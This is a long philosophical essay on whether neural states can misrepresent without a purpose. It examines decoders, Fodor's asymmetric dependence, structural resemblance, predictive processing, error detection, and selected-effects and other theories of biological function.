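A system can have perfect information about something and still fail every time. Suppose a person reaches for a target that appears equally often at each of four places in a row, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. The uncertainty about its place is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With bare eyes, each place produces a different visual state, so the states carry all 2 bits, and every reach lands on the target.

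The person now puts on prism glasses that shift everything one place to the right. A target at place 1 produces the state that a target at place 2 used to produce, and so on up to a target at place 4, which produces the state for a fifth place. The four targets still produce four different states, so anyone who knew about the glasses could work out the target's place from the state without error. The states therefore still carry 2 bits, and their sensitivity is still 1. But until the person adapts, every reach lands one place too far to the right.

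The experimenter could try to detect the fault by pooling trials with and without glasses. If there are equal numbers of each, the state for place 2 comes from a target at place 2 half the time and from a target at place 1 the other half. The states for places 3 and 4 are ambiguous in the same way, and the information falls to 1.25 bits. This drop shows that the two sets of trials follow different schemes, but not which set contains the errors. Counting the rarer scheme as the mistaken one doesn't solve the problem, because if the person wore the glasses for most of the trials, the reaches with bare eyes would count as errors even though only they hit the target.

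### Does a decoder bring its own standard?

In *Use and usability*, Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels at which researchers think about representation. At the level of information, a state represents anything on which it statistically depends. At the level of usable information, that information must also be relevant to the system's goals, be in a format that later processing could extract, or both. At the level of used information, the state must actually affect later processing or behaviour. They do not rank the levels, since each suits different research. Because of cases like the prism glasses, they hold that information alone gives no basis for identifying misrepresentations, which first become possible at the level of usable information.

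One way to identify misrepresentations is by the system's task, but this relies on the system having a purpose. Suppose the fusiform face area responds to electrical outlets exactly as it does to faces. If its task is to help identify other humans, its response to an outlet fails to serve that task and so counts as a misrepresentation.

The other way uses the limits of a decoder, a procedure for inferring a feature from neural activity. A linear decoder multiplies each cell's activity by a fixed weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total reaches a threshold. Researchers often choose linear decoders because a single downstream neuron could do something similar. If faces and outlets produce different patterns that no linear decoder can fully separate, even the best one will misclassify some objects. Baker and colleagues suggest that these mistakes may count as misrepresentations.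 The standard for error here seems to come from what neurons can do, without reference to their purpose.

A linear decoder can make errors even when the cells it reads carry complete information about what it is decoding. For example, two cells, A and B, might respond to 100 pictures. Only A fires for 25 faces, and only B fires for another 25. Neither fires for 25 outlets with two slots, and both fire for 25 outlets with three holes. Together, the cells carry complete information about which pictures are faces. But if A's firing alone reaches the decoder's threshold, and B's alone does too, then both together must also reach it. A linear decoder can therefore get at most 75 pictures right. For instance, if it answers "face" whenever at least one cell fires, it mistakes the 25 outlets with three holes for faces.

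These answers are errors only because the researcher checks them against the faces. Checked against "face or three-holed outlet", the same decoder gets all 100 pictures right. Its limits explain why its answers do not match the faces, but not why they should. A researcher can therefore choose a type of decoder without assuming a purpose, but choosing what it should detect assumes some standard. A decoder trained to detect expensive objects would have made errors about price, but nobody would conclude that the brain had misrepresented the price of an outlet. Attributing the error to the brain requires a reason to think that faces are the right standard for the brain's own activity. Baker and colleagues recognise that such analyses make assumptions about which information is relevant, and that usability alone cannot settle disagreements about an organism's tasks.

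It might help to use the brain's own way of reading the activity instead of a decoder chosen by the researcher. Pohl and colleagues describe a model that does this. It assigns an estimate of a feature to each pattern of activity and should predict a participant's reports trial by trial. If a line is tilted by 30 degrees and the participant reports 25, the model can help locate the fault. The participant misrepresented the tilt if the activity is read as 25 degrees, but something interfered later if it is read as 30. However, the answer "25" is wrong only because the participant is reporting the line's tilt, as the experimenter asked, whereas an animal outside the laboratory has received no such instructions.

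### Adding the effects on behaviour

Causal evidence rules out neural activity that merely accompanies perception. Pohl and colleagues describe an experiment in which Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990) electrically stimulated neurons in monkeys' area MT, which processes visual motion. When they stimulated neurons that respond most strongly to a particular direction of motion, the monkeys' reports shifted towards that direction. The activity therefore affects what the monkeys report, but it would do so whether the report was right or wrong.

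The same is true of the prism glasses. The visual state for place 2 causes a reach to place 2 in the same way with or without the glasses. Without them, the hand finds the target at place 2, but with them it misses because the target is at place 1.

One could use this link to argue that the state represents a target at place 2 because it causes reaches to place 2, and so is false when the target is at place 1. This gives the expected verdict, but it relies on more than causation. The state also causes the person's sleeve to ride up and a shadow to cross the table, and it represents neither of these. To single out the target, one has to treat the movement as a reach *for the target*. If the person had been trying to swat a fly at place 2, the same movement would have been a success.

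Requiring the state to be the only one with this effect does not solve the problem. Suppose the cell that fires to faces and outlets is the only one that can make its owner turn and say hello. Silencing it would stop the greetings to both, so its exclusive role rules out other brain states as the representation of faces without showing that this one represents faces at all. In their preprint, Baker and colleagues accept that even when blocking some activity abolishes an animal's behaviour towards a feature, the activity might represent something more general or more specific than that feature.

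Scientists have known for decades that a frog's optic tectum, a region of the midbrain, responds to small, dark, moving spots and helps to make the frog snap at prey. Baker and colleagues note in *Use and usability* that this has not settled whether the activity represents food or only a small moving object. They also point out that the frog's snapping could be affected by a stroke, by random neural noise, or by stimulating just the right neurons to make it hallucinate a worm. Only the hallucination affects the snapping through what the activity represents. To distinguish it from the other causal influences, Baker and colleagues rely on hypotheses about the frog's goals and about what the parts of its brain contribute to them.

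## Standards of accuracy that do without purpose

According to premise 4, only a purpose or function can fix the standard by which a neural state is wrong. Philosophers have proposed several standards that do not mention purpose. Besides correlation and causal influence, they have appealed to good viewing conditions, dependence between causal laws, structural resemblance, failed predictions, and errors that a system can detect for itself. Each proposal can be tested on the case of Joan, who takes a small fox for a cat. A theory should explain why her belief is about cats and why the fox makes it false.

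### Good light and a clear view

Suppose Joan saw the fox at dusk. In daylight, up close and with a clear view, she would have known it wasn't a cat. One could say that a state represents whatever causes it under normal conditions, and that other causes produce errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces this idea to Dennis Stampe in 1977 and illustrates it with tree rings. In normal weather a tree adds one ring a year, so twelve rings mean twelve years of growth. After an especially bad season a ring may be missing, and counting the rings then gives the wrong age. This explanation of the error doesn't assume that the rings have the purpose of recording the tree's age.

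If "normal" just means "usual", the theory gives the wrong answer for anyone who usually sees badly. Suppose Joan only goes out at dusk, when small foxes cause the state as easily as cats do. Those are her usual conditions, so the state would represent "cat or small fox" and she would make no mistake when a fox causes it.

The theory does better if it appeals to ideal conditions, but then it has to specify what they are ideal for. The Encyclopedia gives the example of a column of mercury whose height depends on both temperature and air pressure. It works as a thermometer only if the pressure stays steady, and as a pressure gauge only if the temperature does. Similarly, daylight is ideal for telling cats from foxes but bad for seeing stars. To know which conditions are ideal for Joan's state, we would already have to know what it is supposed to detect.

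Choosing the conditions in which the state matches something perfectly does not avoid this problem, because too many conditions qualify. In a fox enclosure at dusk, for example, Joan's state would occur when and only when she saw a fox.

The philosopher Robert Cummins raises a related problem in *Covariance II*, a chapter on Jerry Fodor's theory of content. If the mind works by computing with representations, a cat will make someone think of cats only if they attend to it and draw the right inferences from what they know. A description of the ideal conditions would have to include this attention and knowledge, and so would use representation to explain representation. Fodor replied that a theory needs only a reliable link between cats and the state, and can leave the mechanism undescribed. Cummins thinks this makes the task too easy. We could pick one occasion on which a cat caused the state,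 call the mechanism responsible M, and say that M would do the same in similar circumstances. This account doesn't mention representation, but it also doesn't tell us which similarities matter. Cummins compares it to defining caloric, the fluid that people once thought was heat, as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lighted stove, which identifies caloric without explaining what it is.

Fodor himself came to reject the appeal to normal conditions. As the Encyclopedia explains, even if only cats caused the state in good light, it might represent "cat in good light" instead of "cat". It might also represent cats by day and "cat or small fox" at dusk. Unless something ensures that the state keeps its daytime content in the evening, the fox won't make Joan's belief false.

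A purpose could do this, since a state whose purpose is to detect cats still has that purpose when the light fades. It could also explain why daylight is the right condition for testing what the state represents. But the purpose could select only the conditions, and the state's causes in those conditions could then determine its content.

### If cats didn't, foxes wouldn't

Fodor's own solution, asymmetric dependence, doesn't require ideal conditions. Foxes make Joan think of cats only because they look like cats, and cats make her think of cats. If this is right, two counterfactuals are true:

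- If cats did not cause the state, small foxes would not cause it either.
- If small foxes did not cause the state, cats still would.

The link between foxes and the state therefore depends on the link between cats and the state, but not the other way round. On Fodor's theory, the state represents cats if three conditions hold. It must be a law that cats cause the state. Anything else that causes the state must do so only because cats do, while the link between cats and the state must not depend on those other causes. This dependence must also hold now; it is not enough that one link once gave rise to the other.

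The last condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs. A dog may salivate at the sound of a bell only because it first salivated at food, but its salivation does not represent food. The theory also allows for states that really do represent either of two things. If a state represents "cat or fox", its link to cats and its link to foxes do not depend on each other.

Purpose does not appear anywhere in this definition. If the theory worked, Joan's mistake would need no purpose, and premise 4 would be false.

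Cummins doubts that the two counterfactuals are compatible. A cat and a small fox both cause the state through a cat-like look. This arrangement could fail in three places.

| What changes | Would cats still cause the state? | Would foxes still cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Foxes stop looking like cats to Joan | Yes | No |
| Cat-like looks stop causing the state | No | No |
| A disfiguring disease changes how cats look | No | Yes |

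The first change supports the claim that cats would still cause the state if foxes did not. The second supports the claim that foxes would not cause it if cats did not. But no single change supports both, and the third gives the opposite of what Fodor needs. Cummins admits that this is not a decisive objection, since a definition could specify a different change for each counterfactual. People often evaluate different counterfactuals by imagining different changes. It is harder to explain why these are the right changes to imagine, other than that they give the desired content.

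Another objection concerns causes that bypass the senses. An electrode in Joan's brain could produce the same neural activity even if cats had never affected her. Its effect does not depend on the link with cats, so the state fails the second condition. A defender might count only causes that act through the senses, which would exclude the electrode without mentioning purpose. But the theory then has trouble with how cats look. If cats affected Joan through just one pattern of light on the retina, the link from cats to the state would depend on the link from that pattern, and the theory would imply that the state represents the pattern. According to the Encyclopedia, if there were many such patterns, there might be no fundamental link at all, because cats could still cause the state through the others if one stopped working.

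Cummins also describes a girl called Broomhilda, whose tribe needs mice for a potion. Mice are so rare that she learns to catch them by practising on shrews. She has never seen a mouse and wouldn't recognise one, but she knows that only mice work in the potion. Shrews trigger her state only because the training is for catching mice, and mice would not trigger it without her practice on shrews. Each link depends on the other, so asymmetric dependence gives the content "mouse or shrew". Yet the state seems to represent mice, and to be mistaken when a shrew triggers it. Fodor replies that only her present dispositions count, however she acquired them. But her present dispositions don't favour mice if she can't learn to tell the two animals apart, whereas the purpose of her training does.

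This example shows that purpose may give the better answer when the two disagree, but not that Fodor's asymmetric dependence relies on purpose. The Encyclopedia also raises a worry about where the dependence comes from. A neural state is a set of chemical events, and many things could cause it independently of cats. Saying that foxes cause Joan's state only because it means "cat" and she takes foxes for cats assumes the content that the theory was meant to explain. Alternatively, learning may have shaped a mechanism for recognising cats, which foxes sometimes set off. Purpose would then explain why the dependence exists without being part of the standard of accuracy.

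### The map and what it is a map of

A map can be wrong about a town without the town having caused it under ideal conditions. Resemblance theories extend this idea to the brain. Facchin, in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, gives a definition of structural similarity with two parts. There must be a one-to-one mapping from some parts of the vehicle, v₁, v₂ and so on, to some parts of the target, t₁, t₂ and so on. There must also be a relation R among the parts of the vehicle and a relation R* among the parts of the target such that

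if v₁ R v₂, then t₁ R* t₂,

and likewise for every other pair. On a map of Europe, R might be "is above on the page" and R* "is north of". If the dot for Rome is above the dot for Paris, the map fails to match Europe, because Rome is not north of Paris.

When Joan sees the fox, her visual system might build a structure that mirrors the shape of a cat, with a short muzzle where the fox's is long. This structure would be a good model of a cat, and it is wrong only if it is supposed to match the animal in front of her.

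Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, makes this distinction the basis of a theory of error. A representation's content is what it matches, and its target is what the system is using it to represent on a given occasion. Cummins gives the example of a chess program that is checking whether a line of play leads to stalemate. It needs a representation of the position after those moves, but it builds an accurate representation of a different position, which is a stalemate, and so it rejects the line. The position after the moves is the target and the stalemate position is the content. For Cummins, the error is the mismatch between the two, so they must be able to vary independently.

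This theory also explains errors that Joan could not have avoided. *More about Error*, a later chapter of the same book, calls an error "forced" if the system has no representation that would fit the target. If Joan's brain could represent cats but not foxes, she would get the fox wrong however carefully she looked. It would still be an error, because the fox would still be the target.

Cummins uses functions to select the target. If the visual system's function is to represent the layout of nearby objects, for example, its target is whatever layout is there at the time. On this account, error requires a purpose, but a representation's content comes from its structure. Premise 4 is then true only on the weaker reading, on which a standard requires a purpose but is not fully determined by it.

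Causes might instead determine the target in perception, but they can't when the target is in the future. The Encyclopedia describes a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph resembles both twins, but it is of Judy because she was in front of the camera. Similarly, Joan's state might be about the fox because the fox caused it, and inaccurate because its structure matches a cat. This is a promising explanation of perceptual error without purpose, but it still faces the distality problem, because light and activity in Joan's retina also caused the state. It doesn't work for the chess program, because the position after the moves has not yet occurred and so cannot have caused anything. The same is true when an animal plans a route it has not yet taken.

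Content is also a problem, because structural similarity is very easy to find. The map with Rome above Paris is wrong if "above" corresponds to "north of", but right if it corresponds to "south of". Millikan (2021), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, argues that a structure can match almost anything under a suitable rule for reading it. The chess program's data could represent any position. Cummins accepts that a representation represents everything it matches, but then there is no definite fact about whether it matches its target until something fixes the rule. Millikan thinks the rule comes from the consumer, the part of the system that uses the representation, and from how natural selection or learning designed it to do so. On this view, purpose helps fix the content as well as the target.

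A defender of structural theories can reply that strange rules don't matter if the brain cannot use them. Facchin sets such rules aside for this reason, following Shea, who calls the useful similarities "exploitable". This excludes a great many rules without mentioning purpose, but a brain could often exploit more than one of those that remain. Someone could read the same map with north or south at the top, and would get lost if they mixed the two up. Their actual use of the map doesn't settle which reading is correct, because people can misread maps. Millikan therefore appeals to proper use, which again involves purpose.

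Coelho Mollo, in *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation*, suggests a more limited role for purpose, which might determine which brain processes are computations. Only states involved in computation would then be candidates for representing anything. Glial cells and blood vessels help keep the brain working but, as far as we know, do not compute, so they would not represent anything even if their structure happened to match something in the world. A state's role in a computation also makes some contents implausible. Coelho Mollo acknowledges that these constraints are not enough to settle what each state represents.

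### When a prediction fails

Predictive processing, a theory of the brain, already seems to include a standard of error. Williams (2017), in *Predictive Processing and the Representation Wars*, explains that on this theory the brain has a generative model, an internal model of the causes of its sensory signals. The model is a hierarchy in which low levels track rapidly changing details such as shading, and higher levels track more stable things such as objects. Each level predicts the activity of the level below, and the lowest predicts the signals from the senses. The prediction error, which is the difference between the prediction and what arrived, travels back up the hierarchy. The brain can then revise the model to reduce the error.

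The philosopher Jakob Hohwy has argued that minimising prediction error explains all aspects of the mind. If he is right, one might hope to define misrepresentation as a model's failure to predict its input. Joan's brain would be wrong about the fox because its model of a cat predicts the wrong signals. We could then judge the model against the incoming signals without asking what it is for.

At dusk, however, the model may predict the signals well. Suppose that before Joan looks, her brain assigns a probability of 0.95 to a cat being in the garden and 0.05 to a small fox. The two animals look the same in poor light, so looking doesn't change these probabilities. Her brain's best guess is still "cat", which is false because the animal is a fox, even though none of the signals were unexpected.

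Then the animal barks. Suppose that the probability of such a sound is 0.2 if the animal is a fox and 0.001 if it is a cat. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a fox is now

(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91.

The bark produces a large prediction error, which leads Joan's brain to change its guess. But her belief was false before the bark, when there was hardly any prediction error, and it would have stayed false if the fox had slipped away silently.

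A true belief can also lead to prediction error. If the animal had been a cat with an unusual cough, the sound would have surprised Joan even though she was right. So a mismatch with the next input is neither necessary nor sufficient for a belief about the world to be false. The brain can learn from a mismatch because it is evidence that the belief is false. Hohwy and Alex Kiefer themselves distinguish a measure of misrepresentation that the system can access from an objective one, which depends on whether the model corresponds to the facts.

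A more promising standard includes prediction error from inputs after the next one. One could say that Joan's belief is false because it would produce more prediction error than "fox" if she kept investigating. This covers the case where the fox slips away, since she would have discovered her mistake if she had followed it with a torch. But if she had kept watching from the same window in the same light, "cat" would have continued to predict the signals as well as "fox". The theory therefore needs to specify which further observations count, which is the problem of ideal conditions again.

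Action adds a further difficulty because, according to Williams, the brain can also reduce prediction error by changing its input instead of its model. For example, Joan could shut the window and never hear the bark. In the most ambitious versions of the theory, this is also how people move. To stretch out an arm, the brain predicts the sensations that an outstretched arm would produce, and reflexes move the arm until the prediction comes true. While the arm is still by Joan's side, the prediction doesn't match the signals from her muscles. This mismatch is part of how the movement works, and Joan has no false belief about where her arm is.

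The theory must therefore distinguish predictions that should fit the world from predictions that should change it. A mismatch tends to make us revise the first kind and move in response to the second. But Joan can respond to the bark in either way, and shutting the window doesn't correct her belief. We can say she ought to have revised her model only if we know what that part of the model is for, or have some other reason to think it should match the garden.

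Williams combines prediction with structural resemblance. The generative model represents the world because its structure resembles the network of causes that produces the sensory signals. Williams thinks its function is to help the organism keep its internal state within the narrow range in which it can survive, rather than to copy the world for its own sake, so it models the parts of the organism's surroundings that matter for survival. On this account, purpose determines which features of the world the model should match, and the model's structure determines how it represents them. *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* (Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito, 2020) is more sceptical and defends a modified version of the view that representational contents are useful fictions. If they were only fictions, there would be no literal error for a purpose to explain.

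### Mistakes that the system can find

Prediction error is important, even if it is not the same as falsity, because it allows a system to discover its own mistakes. The philosopher Mark Bickhard thinks any adequate theory of representation must explain how a system can do this. Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, describe Bickhard's view as starting from action. An agent expects an action to have a certain result, and can recognise when the result doesn't follow. For example, a dog that digs for a bone, unaware that its owner has removed it, can discover that the bone is not there.

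Fodor noticed the same difference between people and frogs. The mere appearance of a dagger may startle Macbeth, but he can find out that there is no dagger. Fodor thought a frog that snaps at small metal pellets has no way to tell them from flies. If a system must be able to detect an error for it to count as one, the frog's state would not misrepresent the pellet as a fly.

One reason for this requirement is dissatisfaction with purposes that depend on history. *What does it mean to represent?* follows Bickhard in objecting that what happened to a frog's ancestors is outside the frog's brain, so it cannot affect what the brain does now. Only an outside observer could use this history to say when the frog is wrong, and the observer's own representations would then need explaining. A teleosemanticist can reply that a standard can exist without anyone knowing it. A coin is counterfeit because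 of where it came from, even if every vending machine accepts it and nobody finds out. But the worry remains that such a standard would not help explain behaviour.

The paper's alternative treats representations as memory patterns that experience can show to be wrong. In its main example, the concept of salt includes the patterns "looking, white" and "tasting, salty". Someone who looks at white grains completes the first pattern and infers that the grains are salt. If the grains then taste sweet, only the "tasting" half of the second pattern is present. In the paper's simulated neural network, one type of error unit responds when an expected feature is missing, and another responds when an unexpected feature appears. Both inhibit the unit for salt, so the network stops classifying the grains as salt.

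Joan's concept of a cat could work in the same way. The fox fits the pattern for how cats look, but when it barks, an error unit responds to the unexpected sound. On this view, her state was supposed to represent a cat because she could find out that it didn't fit. By contrast, an artificial network that only classifies faces as old or young by their wrinkles might classify a young face with painted wrinkles as old. According to the paper, the network has made no mistake from its own perspective, because the wrinkles it responds to are there.

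This account explains an important ability, but it may require too much of representation. *Error detection is not necessary for representation* argues that requiring error detection is unmotivated and excludes representations that scientists posit to explain visual illusions. The visual system can keep presenting an illusion without detecting the error. A defender could reply that the whole person can detect it, perhaps with a ruler, even if the visual system can't. But then the accuracy of a visual state would depend on the person's other abilities, and an animal with the same visual system but no way to detect the error would not have an illusion.

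The view that detection creates the standard also has a problem, because error detectors can make mistakes. If a cat coughs and the sound resembles a bark, Joan's error units may respond and lead her to give up a true belief. If whatever the error units rejected were false by definition, this could not be a mistake, so the standard of accuracy must not depend on what they do.

The memory patterns might supply such a standard. Joan's belief could be accurate if the animal really has all the features in her patterns for cats, whether or not she checks them. This standard does not mention purpose, and it would make her wrong about the fox even if the fox slipped away in silence. However, a substance that passed every test in someone's patterns for salt would count as salt for that person, even if its chemistry were quite different. The standard would also make Joan wrong about a real cat that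 had lost its voice, if her patterns included mewing. A defender of this standard could let some features matter more than others, but would have to specify which. Another problem is that the patterns consist of features such as "white" and "salty", so a theory of content must still explain how the brain represents these.

Some philosophers therefore combine error detection with purpose. Krystyna Bielecka, in *I err therefore I think* (2019), accepts that Fodor, Dretske and Millikan address the possibility of error but finds that they don't explain how a system could detect it. Bielecka adds checks for coherence among representations to a teleosemantic theory. *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms* likewise gives representational mechanisms the biological function of representing and adds mechanisms that check for error. If Joan's eyes indicate a cat and her ears indicate a fox,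 a coherence check can reveal that something is wrong, but not which of them is wrong. Two representations can also agree while both are false. The purpose supplies the standard of accuracy, and the check explains how a failure to meet it can affect what the system does next.

Bielecka and Miłkowski also distinguish error detection from ordinary feedback. A control system can adjust itself whenever its output drifts, without being sensitive to the content of any model. More complex systems can compare a model with several sources of feedback and revise it when they conflict. Bielecka and Miłkowski link detectable error to learning and successful action, but they still assume that representations have functions, so they aren't trying to do without purpose.

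### How much of premise 4 is left

Nobody has proved Premise 4, because nobody has shown that every possible standard of accuracy must involve a purpose. Asymmetric dependence, whatever its other faults, shows that a standard of accuracy can at least be stated without appealing to a purpose. The failure of several theories also doesn't show that the next one will fail. Someone might combine them, for example by using causes to select the targets of perception and using memory patterns to fix the contents.

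Theories that avoid purpose have trouble with particular cases, such as the misread map, the planned chess move or the fox that slips away. Adding a purpose helps with each, but not always in the same way. For Cummins the purpose selects a target, while for Millikan it also fixes how to read the representation. A more plausible version of premise 4 would compare theories and say that none so far gives neural states a satisfactory standard of accuracy in all these cases unless a purpose has some part in it. This supports the claim that representations need a purpose, but not the stronger claim that the purpose alone determines what they represent.

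The comparison also depends on whether purposes are precise enough to determine what a representation is about. Coelho Mollo describes a dilemma: theories without purpose assign too many contents, while theories that appeal to purpose have difficulty choosing between contents that served an animal equally well. For example, purpose may not settle whether a frog's brain represents food or small moving spots, because the two occur together in the frog's usual surroundings. Fodor had a similar doubt about selection. In the Encyclopedia's version, rabbits that freeze when they see a dog survive more often, but they are the same rabbits that freeze at anything that looks like a dog. It would be unfair to reject asymmetric dependence for failing to separate a cat from the look of a cat if an appeal to purpose can't separate them either.

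## Where the purpose of a brain state could come from

A can opener is for opening cans because somebody designed it to open them. Nobody designed the frog's optic tectum, and even if somebody had, the designer's plans would themselves be mental representations. Explaining representation by purpose and purpose by plans would therefore be circular. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the functions in a teleological theory of content cannot depend on anything that already has content.

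A brain state must also keep its purpose when it fails to fulfil it. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) gives the example of a defective can opener that won't open a can no matter how hard anyone forces it, though opening cans is still its function. Every theory of function can therefore be tested by whether it lets a part have a function that the part is unable to perform. If it doesn't, damage to a part would remove its function, and the damaged part would no longer be failing at anything.

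This test is harder than it may look. A healthy visual system fooled by a mirror can still locate cups, so a theory could allow for that mistake even if it held that every function requires an ability. But a damaged visual system may have lost the ability, and the theory would then have to deny that it still has the function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, the literature often neglects the difference between malfunctioning and being unable to function.

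### Effects that explain their own causes

Biologists say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. The philosopher Justin Garson points out that this is puzzling, because deterring flies is an effect of having stripes, and an effect doesn't normally explain its own cause. The explanation works because it concerns earlier zebras. Their stripes deterred flies, so they left more offspring than zebras without stripes, and today's zebras inherited the pattern without anyone having to plan it.

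Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defined the proper function of a trait, such as an organ, as whatever traits of that type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, and that led natural selection to favour the genes for the trait. Ancestors could pass on their genes by having offspring or by helping relatives to have them. For example, ancestral hearts pumped blood and made a thumping sound. The pumping kept our ancestors alive and is why genes for building hearts spread, while the thumping made no such difference. The function of a heart today is therefore to pump blood, and the sound is a side effect.

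This theory passes the test because a diseased heart that cannot pump has the same ancestry as a healthy one, and so has the same function. As Garson explains, whether a trait has a function depends on its history, not on its present ability to perform that function.

A function in this sense need not be typical of the species. In the ruff, a wading bird, about 1 per cent of males look like females, and selection may keep a trait that rare because it is useful only when few animals have it. Garson holds that the unusual features of these males have functions, even though nearly all other males lack those features.

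However, defining a trait's function by selection in the distant past can give the wrong result. Selection favoured the forelimbs of the emu's ancestors for flight, but an emu's small wings are not for flying. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed that only recent selection determines function. Selection can continue even after every member of a species has a trait, because it still removes harmful mutations as they arise, but it stops during periods without variation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal that the trait keeps its function during such periods as long as it remains useful.

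### Purposes acquired within a lifetime

Human brains can represent mobile phones and bus timetables, which are too recent to have influenced the brain's evolution. If only natural selection could confer functions, it would be hard to see how anyone could have a false belief about a timetable. Selection theorists therefore usually allow learning to confer functions as well. In one of Garson's examples, an infant learns that a piercing cry attracts its father's attention better than a softer one, and so uses the piercing cry more often. The cry's function is to attract the father's attention, because that effect explains why the infant kept using it.

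Synapses, the connections between neurons, do not reproduce, so selection cannot favour those that reproduce more. But some last longer than others because of what they do. Garson therefore defines a trait's function as an activity that caused its "differential reproduction, or its differential retention, in a population".

An experiment from the 1960s shows how synapses can compete. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one eye of newborn kittens closed. After a few months, most cells in the kittens' visual cortex responded only to the eye that had stayed open. Closing both eyes did not make the cells respond to only one eye, which suggests that the more active synapses for the open eye had driven out those for the closed eye, which had not simply withered from disuse. On Garson's theory, the surviving synapses have the function of passing on signals from the open eye, since this is why they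 survived. If a toxin later blocked one of them, it would still have this function but be unable to perform it.

Critics object that the definition also gives functions to rocks. Soft rocks on a beach erode faster than hard ones, until only the hard ones remain. But hardness is not *for* resisting the waves, and a hard rock that crumbles has not malfunctioned. Garson tries to exclude such cases by requiring the items to belong to a population. The rocks arguably do not form a population in the relevant sense, because they erode more or less independently, whereas the survival of one synapse helps to eliminate another. *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* raises a similar objection about organisms of different species, which do compete with one another, so requiring competition may not be enough.

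Millikan has another way to give functions to new things. She holds that something can have a function because it is a copy of earlier things that did something useful, and exists because they did it, but that it can also derive a function from the device that produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates derived functions with the octopus, which changes the pattern on its skin to match its surroundings. Suppose an octopus settles on a patch of seabed unlike any its ancestors encountered. Selection cannot have favoured the pattern it now produces, because no earlier octopus had that pattern. But selection did favour the mechanism that produces patterns, because they hid earlier octopuses. The new pattern derives its function of hiding this octopus in this place from that mechanism. If the mechanism goes wrong and produces bright stripes on dull sand, the stripes still have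 the function of hiding the octopus, although they cannot hide it.

Brain states could get functions in the same way. Suppose selection favoured a mechanism for learning to recognise individual faces. When someone meets a new colleague, the mechanism forms a state whose derived function is to recognise that colleague. If the colleague's sister triggers that state the next morning, the state is already in error. On Garson's theory, it could not be in error until the underlying connections had outlasted others because of what they do. Garson considers it arbitrary to restrict direct functions to things that reproduce or are copies, while Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* defends Millikan's approach. A new state can eventually be wrong on both theories, but they differ on how soon.

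### Purposes without a past

Suppose a mutation enables a bacterium to digest a new type of sugar. On a selection theory, this ability has no function until selection has favoured it. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, find this counterintuitive because the ability helps the bacterium survive from the start. They prefer what Baker and colleagues call a forward-looking theory, on which a part's function depends on what it contributes to the organism's goals.

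Such a theory has to explain what a goal is without assuming that the organism has anything in mind. On one approach, a goal is an outcome that a system would reach from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Baker and colleagues note that the least demanding versions of this approach count a Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine's speed, as goal-directed. The theory must also account for systems whose goals conflict.

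Gualtiero Piccinini and Corey Maley instead start from biological goals, which *Situated Neural Representations* lists as survival, development, reproduction and helping others. They are goals only in the sense that they take work, and that a population would eventually die out if all its members failed at them. A part's function is its stable contribution to one or more of these goals. Transmitting signals is a function of neurons, for example, but producing heat is only a by-product. The contribution must be stable because almost anything can help by chance. Dong and Piccinini imagine someone whose headache sends them to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys their office. The headache saves their life, but that does not make escaping bombs a function of headaches.

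On this theory, a damaged retina keeps the function of responding to light because other retinas of its type can still do so. The theory therefore passes the test, but only if there are healthy retinas elsewhere. If an infection blinded every member of a species at once, there would be none left. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Maley and Piccinini allow the relevant population to extend into the past. This would solve the problem, but it makes the theory partly historical.

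Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) base functions on the way living things maintain themselves. A candle flame maintains itself in a simple way, because its heat vaporises wax and draws in oxygen, which keep it burning. Mossio and colleagues call this circular dependence organisational closure. They think it gives a system a standard of its own, because the system must behave in certain ways or cease to exist. A flame has no parts with functions, however, since everything in it contributes to a single pattern. An animal's body produces distinct parts that contribute in different ways. The heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping helps to maintain the body, which produces and maintains the heart. In this sense the heart is there because it pumps, and its function doesn't depend on its evolutionary history.

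It is less clear how this theory applies to parts that have lost their abilities. Mossio and colleagues observe that people who lose their sight can find new ways of getting food and moving around. They call this a new "regime of self-maintenance", and it no longer requires the eyes to respond to light. The eyes can still have the function of responding to light if their function depends on what eyes of this type contribute in other people. The definition refers to types of trait, so it can pass the test, but like Piccinini's theory it then needs a way to group individual parts into types.

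Mossio and colleagues suggest that, under the theory, the sound of a heartbeat might also have a secondary function, because doctors use it to make diagnoses that help keep people alive. Neander's definition does not give hearts this function.

According to Bence Nanay's modal theory, a part has the function of doing something, roughly, if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. This definition doesn't depend on the part's ancestors or on comparison with other parts. A detached retina would help its owner if it responded to light, so it has that function. But the test seems too easy to pass. It would also help if retinas could detect dangerous radiation, and nobody thinks everyone's retinas are failing to do so. The theory therefore needs a limit on which possibilities count.

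### A role in an explanation

In 1975, two decades before his theory of error, Robert Cummins proposed an account of function that doesn't refer to purposes. On this account, a part has a function relative to an explanation of what the whole system can do if that explanation relies on something the part can do. For instance, clouds have the function of producing rain relative to an explanation of how the water cycle keeps the soil moist. Millikan accepts that clouds function *as* producers of rain, but denies that this gives them a purpose.

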